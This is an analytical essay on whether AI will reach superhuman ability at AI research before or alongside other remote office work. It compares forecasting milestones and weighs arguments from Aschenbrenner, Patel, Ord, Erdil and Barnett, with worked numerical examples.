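# Will AI become superhuman at AI research before other work, or at about the same time?

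## What is being compared, and what counts as superhuman

AI research, usually called AI R&D in the field, is the work of making better AI models. It consists of engineering, choosing and running experiments, analysing the results and setting direction. The companies that build the leading models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now use those models to help build the next ones. As early as 1964, the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than a person would set off an "intelligence explosion", because such a machine could design an even smarter one.

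Forecasters who take that prospect seriously disagree about what comes first. Some expect AI to outdo the best human AI researchers while it still does much other office work badly, and to master that work later. Others think an AI able to do all of AI research could already do most other office jobs. A third group expects AI to take over the engineering while people continue to provide the research judgement.

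The order determines whether society sees wide automation before or after AI speeds up its own development. If bookkeeping and customer support are automated first, governments can watch automation spread while people still largely set the pace of AI progress. If AI research is automated first, the speed-up starts inside a handful of companies. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. In the bad case it describes, AI progress accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside the company and suddenly have a very large impact. In a milder case, an AI that can do AI research might still need a lot of data, or slow trial and error, to learn other jobs, and that lag could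 leave time for policy.

### From an idea to a better model

Suppose a team at an AI company suspects that its model is weak at long mathematical proofs because the training text contains millions of near-copies of the same homework solutions. Someone has to think of this and decide that it deserves a share of the company's chips ahead of forty other ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats finding and ranking ideas as a separate stage of research. It mentions an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks (standard tests for models), in some cases more accurately than human experts.

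The team then designs a test. It will train two small models, one on the full text and one on text without the near-copies, and compare them on proofs that neither has seen. The team must decide how similar two solutions have to be before one is removed, since a loose rule would also remove useful worked examples. It then writes a program to find the near-copies, changes the training software, and does a good deal of debugging. Small runs may then need little attention. A large run spreads over many machines, and Chan and colleagues note that monitoring it is tricky and relies on rules of thumb and intervention on the fly.

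Suppose the filtered model does two points better on proofs and one point worse on physics. The cause could be chance, a bug, or a filter that removed physics problems along with the homework. An analyst has to work out which, and may ask for another run. Finally, somebody decides whether to use the change in training the company's next main model, where a mistake is far more serious than in the small test.

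The steps depend on one another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's staff use AI agents, which are models that carry out many-step tasks on a computer. It says that capabilities advance when all the steps go right together, and that a failure at any step can constrain the entire loop. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

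Companies divide this work roughly between two kinds of staff. Research engineers write code, monitor runs, fix bugs and build datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and allocate computing power. Toner and colleagues rank the tasks roughly by how hard they look to automate, starting with engineering, then conducting experiments, then ideation, and finally strategy and leadership. The harder tasks require research taste, the field's term for skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides the work much more finely, into over sixty tasks in six categories. It splits a task wherever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times.

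### The milestones

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has defined three relevant milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone also covers research taste. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

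The notes to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) define these levels more exactly for forecasting. An Automated Coder, if deployed in the present day, would by itself be as productive as all the company's human coders working without AI, while using no more than 5% of the company's computing power. A SAR must also meet that test and, using 1% of the computing power, match the research taste of a human staff in which everyone is as skilled as the top researcher. A TED-AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not do all of these jobs at once, but it must be able to take on any 10% of them with half of the country's AI computing power.

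In these terms, the dispute over order is about the gap between SAR and TED-AI. "Other work" here means work that a person can do at a computer, which excludes nursing and roofing. The AI Futures Project calls its model's translation from AI research ability to general ability "very rough", so the model's estimate of the gap depends on a guess about the question in dispute.

In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), another forecaster, grades automation by how far a field's output would fall if all the people were removed. Cotra observes that in every major sector the drop has always been 100%. Tractors and combine harvesters, for example, stand idle without people. A field reaches adequacy when machines alone can make some progress, however slow and clumsy. It reaches parity when removing the AIs would slow it down more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy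 when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where computers alone win more games per dollar than computers with human partners.

Invented numbers make the grades easier to distinguish. Suppose the people and AIs at an AI company together make 100 units of progress a year.

- If the AIs alone would make 3, the company has reached adequacy.
- If the AIs alone would make 45 and the people alone 40, it has reached parity.
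- If the AIs alone would make more than 75, it meets an earlier definition of Cotra's for "full automation of AI R&D", a slowdown of less than 25% when the technical staff go.
- If the AIs alone would make more than 100, it has reached supremacy.

In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI had probably not reached even adequacy at AI research, because agents left to themselves would likely get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. Cotra did not find this obvious, though, and noted that AI might reach adequacy without anyone noticing, since no company would hand its research to AIs that could only just do it. Cotra forecast adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year.

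By these grades, the Automated Coder is parity for coding alone. A SAR is parity with the best researchers in the world rather than with the company's own staff. Neither requires supremacy, so a company with a SAR might still do better by keeping some of its people. The AI Futures Project wrote that a SAR makes all human researchers obsolete, but its own test doesn't require that. In this debate, "superhuman" means better than people working without AI, even if people still have something to add.

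Cotra's yardstick for the rest of the economy also differs from the AI Futures Project's. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra applies the same three grades to AI production, meaning everything that AI systems run on, including chips, factories, power plants, mining and robotics. This is a far harder standard than remote office work, so a forecaster could expect a short gap between AI research and office jobs and a long one between AI research and factories without contradiction. Definitions of AI research differ too. Toner and colleagues count the design and manufacture of better chips as part of AI R&D, while the AI Futures Project's milestones concern software.

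### How wording moves the date

Cotra writes that changing the definition "can easily double or triple" the median forecast of people who expect powerful AI within a few years. OpenAI, for example, has separate goals for two kinds of automated researcher. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached the first, an automated "research intern" that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its target date for the second, an "automated AI researcher" that would set its own research questions according to Fortune (2026), is March 2028.

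Efficiency requirements matter just as much. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. To meet that definition, the company had to be able to use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the best engineer. The Automated Coder, which replaced it as the group's main coding milestone, only has to equal the existing coders. Comparisons between the group's 2025 forecasts and its later ones need to account for this difference.

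*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* is a February 2026 forecast from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Its model does not treat research taste and software engineering as separate skills, so its date could refer to either an Automated Coder or a SAR. Nine months later, in November, Lifland and colleagues expected a SAR in 2027. They had newer evidence, so different definitions can explain only part of the gap between the forecasts.

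The wording of a question can shift answers even when it logically should not. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, but 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. A machine that is better at every task could presumably do every occupation, so the 69-year gap is hard to read as a considered forecast. Some milestones are also defined so loosely that people disagree about whether they have already been reached. OpenAI has defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Around New Year 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that one model, Claude Opus 4.5, basically was AGI or at least met OpenAI's definition, but Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence.

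### Partly automated first, fully automated first

Task dispersion is how much AI ability differs from one task to another, and so how far apart in time AI automates them. It can be large even within a single field. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% success rate on software engineering (SWE) tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided that the results are cheap and easy to check. It puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%.

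Steps are complementary when they need one another, so that more of one adds little while another is scarce. A company that can write code a thousand times faster gains less than expected if its staff can still judge only ten results a week. Computer scientists know a version of this as Amdahl's law, under which speeding up some parts of a system brings less and less benefit while other parts stay slow. An online discussion, *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, applies the point to the milestones. On that reading, each milestone refers to the weakest essential skill, so a superhuman coder has to beat all research engineers at all pure engineering tasks, including those hardest for AI.

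An invented example shows how dispersion affects the order. A research job has four tasks. AI becomes able to write the code in 2025, run the experiments and analyse the results in 2026, and choose the next experiment only in 2029. A claims-processing job at an insurer has three tasks. AI becomes able to read the claim and check it against the policy in 2027, and settle disputed cases in 2028.

| Tasks AI can do by the end of | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
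|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research job (4 tasks) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Claims-processing job (3 tasks) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

In this example, the research job is three-quarters automated at the end of 2026, and claims processing is not automated at all. An observer then would be right to say that AI is far ahead in research. But claims processing is fully automated in 2028, a year before research. Which job is automated first therefore depends on whether we mean partial or full automation.

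A job is fully automated only when AI can do every task in it. A job with many unlike tasks, such as AI research, therefore tends to take longer to automate fully, even if AI masters most of those tasks early. People who expect AI research to be automated first often point to how uneven AI's abilities are across fields. That unevenness can put research ahead of other work, but unevenness across the tasks within research delays its full automation.

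The example treats its dates as fixed, but automating three-quarters of a research job might speed up AI progress and bring every later date forward, including those for claims processing. Complementarity limits this speedup. If the four research tasks take equal time and the automated ones come to take no time at all, a researcher can complete at most four times as many projects until AI learns to choose experiments.

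### Ability, use and value

All these dates concern ability, meaning what AI could do if somebody set it to the work. They don't measure how much work people actually hand over or the economic value that results. OpenAI has reported on all three for its research staff. Its agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July 2026, although more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Use grew faster than that might suggest, and by mid-August the research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The value lies in faster research, and OpenAI was more cautious about that. It wrote that agents were meaningfully accelerating progress but that the overall pace probably would not keep up with such figures.

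The gap between benchmark results and real-world effects is wider in the rest of the economy. GPT-5.2, which newer models have long since overtaken, matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from a wide range of jobs. Yet Epoch AI observed that AI's economic effects remained muted. This may be partly because the test misses much of what a job involves. Another reason is that better models take time to have an effect. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* separates four steps: better models, products built on them, early adoption, and the slower adaptation of how people and organisations work. In software engineering, models became widely useful only through coding agents, and programmers then had to learn by trial and error how to produce dependable software with them.

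AI companies get through these steps sooner than an insurer would. Their staff know the models' strengths and weaknesses and choose tasks to suit them. As Toner and colleagues point out, the staff also develop and test new models on the work they know best, which is their own. We would therefore see heavy use of AI in AI research and light use in claims processing even if AI were equally good at both.

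## The view that AI research will be automated first

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion did not assume that AI would surpass people at AI research before other work. In 1965, he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities, in a passage quoted in Eryk Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine's ability to do AI research follows from its ability to do intellectual work in general.

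Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reversed this order in the 2024 book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner argued that automating AI research is enough to set off an intelligence explosion, because the automated researchers can then build AI that automates everything else. Aschenbrenner thought the researcher's job fairly simple to describe: read the literature, think of an idea, test it on a computer, interpret the result and start again. Some of the field's biggest advances were also simple. For example, residual connections, which made very deep networks trainable, amount to adding a layer's input to its output.

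A company whose AI could do AI research could run copies of it on all its chips, perhaps matching the work of 100 million human researchers. Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods had been cutting the computing power needed for the same result to roughly a third each year, a gain of about half an order of magnitude. He thought automated researchers might make ten years of progress at that rate, a 100,000-fold gain, in one year.

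A common view is that AI might need only a tiny lead over people at AI research. Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at the company Baseten, described this view in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. If an agent is just 0.1% better than every human at AI research, a company can run hundreds of thousands of copies, and run them faster as chips improve, until the number of copies makes up for every other bottleneck. O'Neill was describing what other people imagine, and was personally unsure how far today's way of building models is from the best possible one.

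In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz gives the current version of this view in the AI Futures Project's terms: a Superhuman AI Researcher "can narrowly take over AI research", its owners use it to build better AIs, and they quickly end up with a TED-AI. Mowshowitz puts the chance of the first step in 2027 at a little under 50%. In the newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% or higher chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. That is about twice Redwood Research's figure for full automation by the same date.

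### Why AI research might come first

Nearly everything an AI researcher does happens on a computer. A model can write the program for a new training method, start the run and read the result, without waiting for cells to grow or for a supplier to deliver a part. That is a reason to expect AI research to be automated before drug discovery and chip-making. But people also do bookkeeping on a computer, so expecting AI research to be automated before other office work requires a different reason.

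Fast numerical feedback may be a better reason to expect AI research to be automated first. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers usually measure its progress by its loss on held-out text, which they kept out of training. The model gives a probability to each possible next piece of this text, and its penalty is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. The penalty is 1 bit if that probability was a half and 2 bits if it was a quarter. The loss is the average penalty, so lower is better. If two methods use the same computing power and one ends at 2.10 bits and the other at 2.07, researchers can tell without debate that the second did better on that text. A manager comparing two letters to a client has no such number, and may find out only months later whether the client stayed.

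Scores also matter because companies use them to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Every kind of work therefore needs tasks that can be scored, and for most office jobs somebody has to build these by hand. The blogger invertedpassion, in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (2026), gives the example of a cross-border leveraged buyout, in which investors buy a foreign company largely with borrowed money. A data company hires a specialist in such deals to design a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of these environments, and somebody has to repeat the process for each new speciality. AI agents have begun to help build them, for instance by interviewing the specialist.

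AI developers are themselves the specialists in AI research. They know what a good experiment looks like, notice when a model's analysis is wrong, and can turn last month's work into a training task without hiring anyone. This seems to be the reason that best separates AI research from other office work. Some sceptics' arguments even strengthen it. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli points out that people who expect a long wait for superintelligence often blame the difficulty of collecting data in fields outside AI research. If they are right, other work will take longer to automate, and AI research will be further ahead of it.

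Code gives the developers another advantage. The internet has a vast amount of it, often with tests that show whether it works and a history of how people fixed it. A model can also practise by writing programs and running them. This helps with the engineering, which is a large part of AI research. It helps less with deciding which experiments to try, because published papers mostly describe the ones that worked. AI companies have their own records of failed runs, but nobody outside them can say how much a model learns from those.

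AI companies also have a strong financial incentive to automate research. Automating a researcher improves every product an AI company sells and brings the next model sooner, so the company can justify spending far more on it than an insurer could to save a claims handler's salary. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of AI users went from using about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day per person at the start of summer 2026 to over $7,000 a day by the end of August. Over 250 working days, the August rate would come to about $1.75 million per researcher. Such spending shows how much the company wants automated research and means that it will work on the hard parts early, though it doesn't make them any easier.

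### Patel's argument from mathematics

The OpenAI figures appear in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), in which Patel explained a change of mind. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel thought AI as good as the best humans at AI research was a couple of years away, possibly a couple of months, and that AI would then match experts in every field by 2030. Patel cited the speed-up that METR had measured at Anthropic, but much of the argument rests on mathematics.

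Patel recalls how fast AI improved at mathematics. In 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 it could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition, and in 2025 AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 AI began to solve open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though people could still object that perhaps nobody had seriously tried those problems or that a similar solution was already in print. That September, OpenAI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The problem was whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down.

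OpenAI set 10,000 agents on that problem for 88 hours, and they produced 130 billion tokens, or pieces of words. In a conversation with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (2026), Patel estimated that this equals 4,000 years of full-time thinking by one person. Brown said that many agents are less efficient than one, because no single agent sees the whole problem, but that they finish much sooner. Live Science (September 2026) reports a dispute over how much of the idea came from the agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies seeing that work. If Buckmaster is right, the case is weaker evidence of what agents can do when given only the statement of a problem, but it would still show that they can turn an idea into a proof very quickly.

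Patel concedes that AI's progress has been uneven. AI has done best on problems that somebody has already stated and whose answers a machine or an expert can check, such as finding a counterexample to a conjecture. It has done much less to create new theories. Patel's central claim is that this unevenness matters less in machine learning than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, and they care about many obscure conjectures mainly because work on them may lead to new concepts. An AI company wants a recipe that makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and it can use the recipe without knowing why it works. So an AI company would gain a great deal from testing a long list of training methods, even though working through a long list of conjectures has limited value to mathematics.

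On this view, AI doesn't need to be good at most jobs before it can automate AI research. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that current models are still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do the job of Patel's video editor. Patel expects models that are unusually good at machine learning to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6. The resulting models would then be able to do the video editor's job.

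### Could someone have invented the transformer earlier?

Patel uses the transformer to show how much a patient search through known ideas might find. Researchers at Google published this design, which nearly all current language models use, in June 2017. Earlier language models passed information along a sentence one word at a time. A transformer uses attention, which lets the model draw on any other word directly and so process a whole passage in parallel. Many researchers had seen before 2017 that attention was promising for both purposes. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas, whose reasoning Patel summarises, thinks someone could have put the transformer together two years earlier.

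The publication dates roughly support this. Researchers described attention for machine translation in September 2014, residual connections in December 2015, and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, in July 2016. The original transformer used all three, so nobody could have found all its exact parts in the literature in June 2015. But highway networks and batch normalisation, which are similar to the later two, had been published by then. Someone might well have built a cruder transformer with them, though we can't know how well it would have worked on the chips of the time.

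The search looks easier in hindsight than it was, because Douglas already knows which ideas to combine. A researcher in 2015 might have had a list of thirty promising ideas and suspected that four of them would work well together. There are 27,405 ways to choose four from thirty. At $100 a trial, testing them all would cost $2.7 million, which a large company could easily afford, so AI agents could try every combination instead of relying on a researcher's taste. At $10,000 a trial, the bill would be $274 million, and the researcher would need the taste to skip most of the combinations.

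The transformer may also be an unusual kind of advance. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data accounted for more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly through better methods of filtering text and generating artificial text. This fits Patel's argument better than the transformer does, because machine-learning researchers can improve filtering by trying and scoring many recipes, without expertise in any other field. But the comparison used public pretraining datasets, so it provides little evidence about the specialist environments that AI companies buy for later stages of training, where outside expertise plays a much larger part.

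### Ord's objection

In August 2026, before the Navier–Stokes result, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that it was premature to think human mathematicians were finished. He argued that proof is only one layer of mathematics. Eminent mathematicians once spent something like half their working lives on numerical calculation, until machines took that over. Software then took over much of the work of rearranging formulas. Machines are now taking over proof too, but Ord places asking the right questions and opening new fields above it.

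Asking good questions is hard because there are so many possible questions. More mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. Ord writes that even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out. (That problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points can lie exactly one unit apart, and in May 2026 AI disproved the leading conjecture about it.) A mathematician has to find the few good questions without looking at most of the bad ones. Ord measures the value of doing this in bits of information. A yes/no question contains all the information in the resulting theorem except one bit, the answer. If a theorem takes 200 bits to write down, whoever posed the question supplied 199 of them.

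Ord found very little evidence either way on whether AI can do this, but saw a reason to doubt it. There is no good test of whether a question is worth asking, so there is no good reward for training the skill. It can also take a century to check a conceptual breakthrough, a point that came up in Patel's June 2026 discussion of mathematics with Grant Sanderson, who runs the channel 3Blue1Brown.

Patel replies to Ord that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without any of this ability. Patel accepts Ord's description of current systems but denies that the missing skill is as important in machine learning. Both writers cite ideas that people could have had sooner. Ord notes that one could have explained the key ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for two thousand years. Ord takes this to show how rare the gift for opening a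 field is. Patel cites the transformer as an idea that a machine could have found through persistence.

Patel has the stronger argument on one point. An AI company already knows that it wants an idea to produce a better model, and it can often find out in days or weeks whether the idea did. Each result is therefore also evidence of whether the experiment was a good choice, and that evidence can be used to train AI to choose well, a skill for which Ord sees no reward in mathematics. The early experiment that Chan and colleagues mention, in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better, suggests that this can work when the ideas are already given. It doesn't test whether AI can come up with the better idea itself.

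Events since August have strengthened Ord's description of mathematics but made it less reassuring. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), Mark Braverman counts a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis among AI's recent results, and suggests that human mathematicians may still have a role in deciding which mathematics should be done at all. That decision depends partly on what people want, so they may keep making it even if AI becomes excellent at judging questions. Executives at an AI company could likewise keep the final say over its goals while AI does all the research needed to reach those goals.

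### Where the analogy breaks down

A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language and have a program check every step. The check takes little computing, and its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many earlier attempts failed. Agents can also build on one another's results, because a lemma that passes the check is true. Training methods have no such check. Researchers have to train a model with a method to find out whether it works, and that can be expensive. Patel's comparison of data and designs, a small project by the standards of an AI company, cost somewhere between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 in computing.

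Researchers test methods on small models because large runs cost so much, but even a method that clearly helps a small model can harm a large one. Loss usually falls in a regular way as computing power grows. The excess loss, which is the part a better model could still remove, is roughly *a* × *C*<sup>−*b*</sup>, where *C* is the computing power and *a* and *b* depend on the method. Suppose an old method has *a* = 0.50 and *b* = 0.10, and a new one has *a* = 0.48 and *b* = 0.09.

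| Computing power (small test = 1) | Excess loss, old method | Excess loss, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.480 |
| 100 | 0.315 | 0.317 |
| 10,000 | 0.199 | 0.210 |

With these invented figures, the new method clearly wins the small test, but it loses its lead at about 59 times that size and is about 5% worse at full scale. The team can't detect the difference in *b* from a single small run. It would need runs at several sizes, each repeated often enough to rule out luck.

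In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many fairly small language models to learn how best to divide additional computing power between a larger model and more training text. They concluded that with ten times the computing power, the model should be 5.5 times as large and trained on only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used larger runs and matched the training schedule to the length of each. They found that model and text should grow equally, by a little over three times each for the same tenfold increase. Their model Chinchilla beat another DeepMind model that was four times its size and had used the same computing power. Aschenbrenner lists this correction among the breakthroughs that were little more than fixing a bug. The fix was simple, but it took two years to arrive, and Hoffmann's team trained over 400 models to establish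 it.

Cases like this weaken Patel's claim that an AI company needs only a recipe that works. If researchers understand why a method works, they can better predict whether it will still work in a model a thousand times larger, so theory can save them some very expensive tests. People who hold this view can answer that automated researchers would run careful series of small tests and take only a few winners to full scale, as human teams do now. That answer seems right for methods whose effects grow smoothly with model size, but it is less convincing for abilities that appear only in large models or after long training. People also disagree about how much a shortage of computing power would slow the testing.

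Choosing what to measure is also difficult. Cindy Wu argues on X that turning fuzzy goals into measures that a model can't game is most of the work of building general AI. Patel answers in the November replies that pretraining already has such a measure in held-out loss, and proposes others that don't depend on any one training method. One is how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Another is how quickly an AI that had read only texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. The video game test would need few resources, but the physics test would require training a strong model from scratch on far less text than usual, which nobody could repeat for every new idea.

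Patel also argues that real improvements tend to spread beyond the benchmark where they first appear. Google's researchers designed the transformer to beat the best translation systems, and it also worked well for predicting ordinary text and generating images. Developers first worked out reasoning models on high-school mathematics and simple programs, and people now use them for many other tasks. These are good examples, but they are also famous ones. Many other methods, now mostly forgotten, raised the score on one benchmark and did nothing elsewhere. Judging how often gains spread would require counting those too.

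Two of the researchers on Patel's podcast described how the analogy might fail in practice. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, could imagine AI becoming extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark while remaining persistently worse at real-world work. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some skills that carry over. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, was more concerned with judgement. He said a model can write far more code than a person without making the research a hundred times faster, because the work gets stuck where the model judges badly or can't check itself well enough. In mathematics, a proof checker can catch a model's mistakes before anyone relies on them, but an agent that misreads a training run may base the next fifty experiments on its error before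 anybody notices.

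## The view that other office jobs will be automated first or at the same time

An AI agent that runs experiments unattended for a month has to be good at machine learning, but it also has to notice its own mistakes, remember why it dropped an approach three weeks earlier, cope with awkward software and tell colleagues when the plan changes. A payroll manager needs these more general skills too. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett used this kind of overlap to argue against the idea that AI will "first automate science, then automate everything else". They thought an AI that could do a researcher's whole job could also do most other jobs, and that AI would probably have automated many of the more routine ones by then.

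Erdil and Barnett's opponents picture research as mostly abstract reasoning, such as forming hypotheses, analysing data, writing code and doing mathematics. The reasoning models of early 2025 were better at these tasks than at any others. If research consisted of nothing else, scientists would lose their jobs to AI before shop assistants, estate agents or IT staff did. Erdil and Barnett replied that research also requires other abilities. An AI that does research would have to operate ordinary computer programs by itself, work with a human team, carry a complicated project through to the end and, in many sciences, handle physical equipment.

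The argument works if research requires every skill that the other job requires, plus others. Suppose AI learns to use office software reliably in 2027, to keep a month-long project on track in 2028 and to choose good experiments in 2030. If payroll requires only the first two skills, AI can do payroll in 2028 and research in 2030. But payroll may also require something that research doesn't, such as knowing how a particular firm treats sick pay for staff on short contracts. If AI can't learn that until 2031, it can do research a year before it can do payroll.

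Erdil and Barnett's conclusion also requires that abilities such as long-run coherence carry over from one kind of work to another, and they may not. An agent that has practised on thousands of machine-learning projects might manage a training run for a month and still lose track of its task in an unfamiliar payroll system.

### What the task labels can show

Erdil and Barnett took their evidence from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which lists 14 tasks for medical scientists and rates the importance of each. They judged whether a person could do each task by abstract reasoning alone, meaning purely linguistic, logical or mathematical ability. They answered yes for six, including writing journal articles, applying for grants and teaching. They judged that only one of the five most important tasks could be done this way: standardising drug doses and manufacturing procedures.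 The most important task, rated 92, was following safety procedures around toxic materials.

Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations into those that needed only abstract reasoning, those that needed complex computer use but no physical presence, and those that needed physical presence. They concluded that much of scientific research involves physical work or what they call advanced agency, the ability to pursue a goal through many steps without supervision.

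This is decent evidence that research takes more than reasoning, and a forecaster who looks only at scores on mathematics problems will leave out a large part of the job. It is much weaker evidence about the order of automation, because the exercise covered only research occupations. Someone would have to label the tasks of bookkeepers and claims handlers in the same way and show that those tasks require less of an AI. A claims handler's tasks might well fall mostly into the same middle class, complex computer use.

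The labels are also rough. Erdil and Barnett counted conferring with health departments and advising physicians as tasks that need only reasoning, though they say that reasoning doesn't cover coordination with other people. Moving those two tasks would cut the number of reasoning-only tasks from six to four and help their case. But they also classified planning and directing studies as needing more than abstract reasoning, and an AI could do much of that from a computer. Of the tasks they list, it is the most like an AI researcher's work. Counting tasks also doesn't show how many hours each one takes.

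The labels also don't show when a task will be automated. In early 2025 it was reasonable to assume that tasks labeled "needs agency" wouldn't be automated soon. Agents such as OpenAI's automated research intern have since begun to do some of this work, so this middle category now contains both tasks that AI can do and tasks that it can't.

### AI research has no wet laboratory

Several of the medical tasks that failed Erdil and Barnett's test require physical work, such as preparing cells for analysis or operating an electron microscope, which AI researchers don't do. Bookkeeping doesn't require laboratory work either, so Erdil and Barnett can drop the point about laboratory work and keep the rest of their argument. But the argument then rests entirely on agency, coherence and coordination, and medical science provides little evidence about how hard those are in AI research.

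Mistakes also tend to do less harm in research than in much office work. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finding a useful improvement each time it tries. In 20 independent attempts, it has an 88% chance of finding at least one, and the team can discard the failures. Suppose another agent prepares 500 payslips a month and has a 99% chance of getting each one right. It will make five mistakes a month on average, and the chance that every payslip is right is below 1%. An AI that is often wrong but occasionally has excellent ideas could therefore be valuable in research well before anyone would trust it with payroll.

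The size of this advantage depends on how much it costs to tell good results from bad ones. It is greatest for small, cheap tests with clear scores. It helps AI do part of the research early but helps less with the large decisions a company makes only a few times a year.

Two other differences affect where companies use AI first more than they affect what AI can do. If capable agents are scarce and expensive to run, their owners will assign them to the best-paid work, which includes AI research. Laws and professional rules also require a human for some tasks in fields such as medicine, but few such rules apply to AI research.

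### Software engineering, first and last

Software engineering is a fairer test than medicine because engineers work almost entirely at a computer. Erdil and Barnett, by then at the company Mechanize, wrote *How to fully automate software engineering* (May 2025) with their colleague Tamay Besiroglu. They predicted that the profession might be "one of the first, yet also one of the last" white-collar jobs that AI automates.

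Erdil and colleagues expected AI to write the vast majority of code soon, but they didn't expect this to eliminate most engineers' jobs. People already write only a tiny fraction of the machine code that computers run, because compilers generate it from more readable languages. A web developer in 2000 had to build an endlessly scrolling page by hand, and in 2025 could import one with a single line of code. Employment of software engineers still grew over those 25 years. As AI takes over more of the coding, they expected engineers to spend their time deciding what a product should do, planning features, testing and coordinating with other teams.

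These remaining tasks are hard to train for because they are hard to score automatically. Thorough tests can show whether a change to a program works, but it is much harder to score whether the code will be easy to maintain, whether an early design decision will cause trouble later, or whether the result suits a customer who couldn't say exactly what they wanted. Erdil and colleagues think an AI able to do all this would be a "drop-in remote worker", capable of nearly anything a person could do at a computer. They therefore expect AI to take over a large share of other white-collar jobs before it fully automates software engineering.

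Erdil and colleagues reach this conclusion partly because they define full automation as the point when technology companies no longer need anyone with software engineering expertise. That is close to what Cotra calls supremacy, which a Superhuman AI Researcher need not reach. AI could pass the earlier milestone of Superhuman AI Researcher while a few people with unusual skills remained useful for years. So Erdil and colleagues, who expect companies to need some engineers until late, and the forecasters who expect AI research to speed up very early could both be right.

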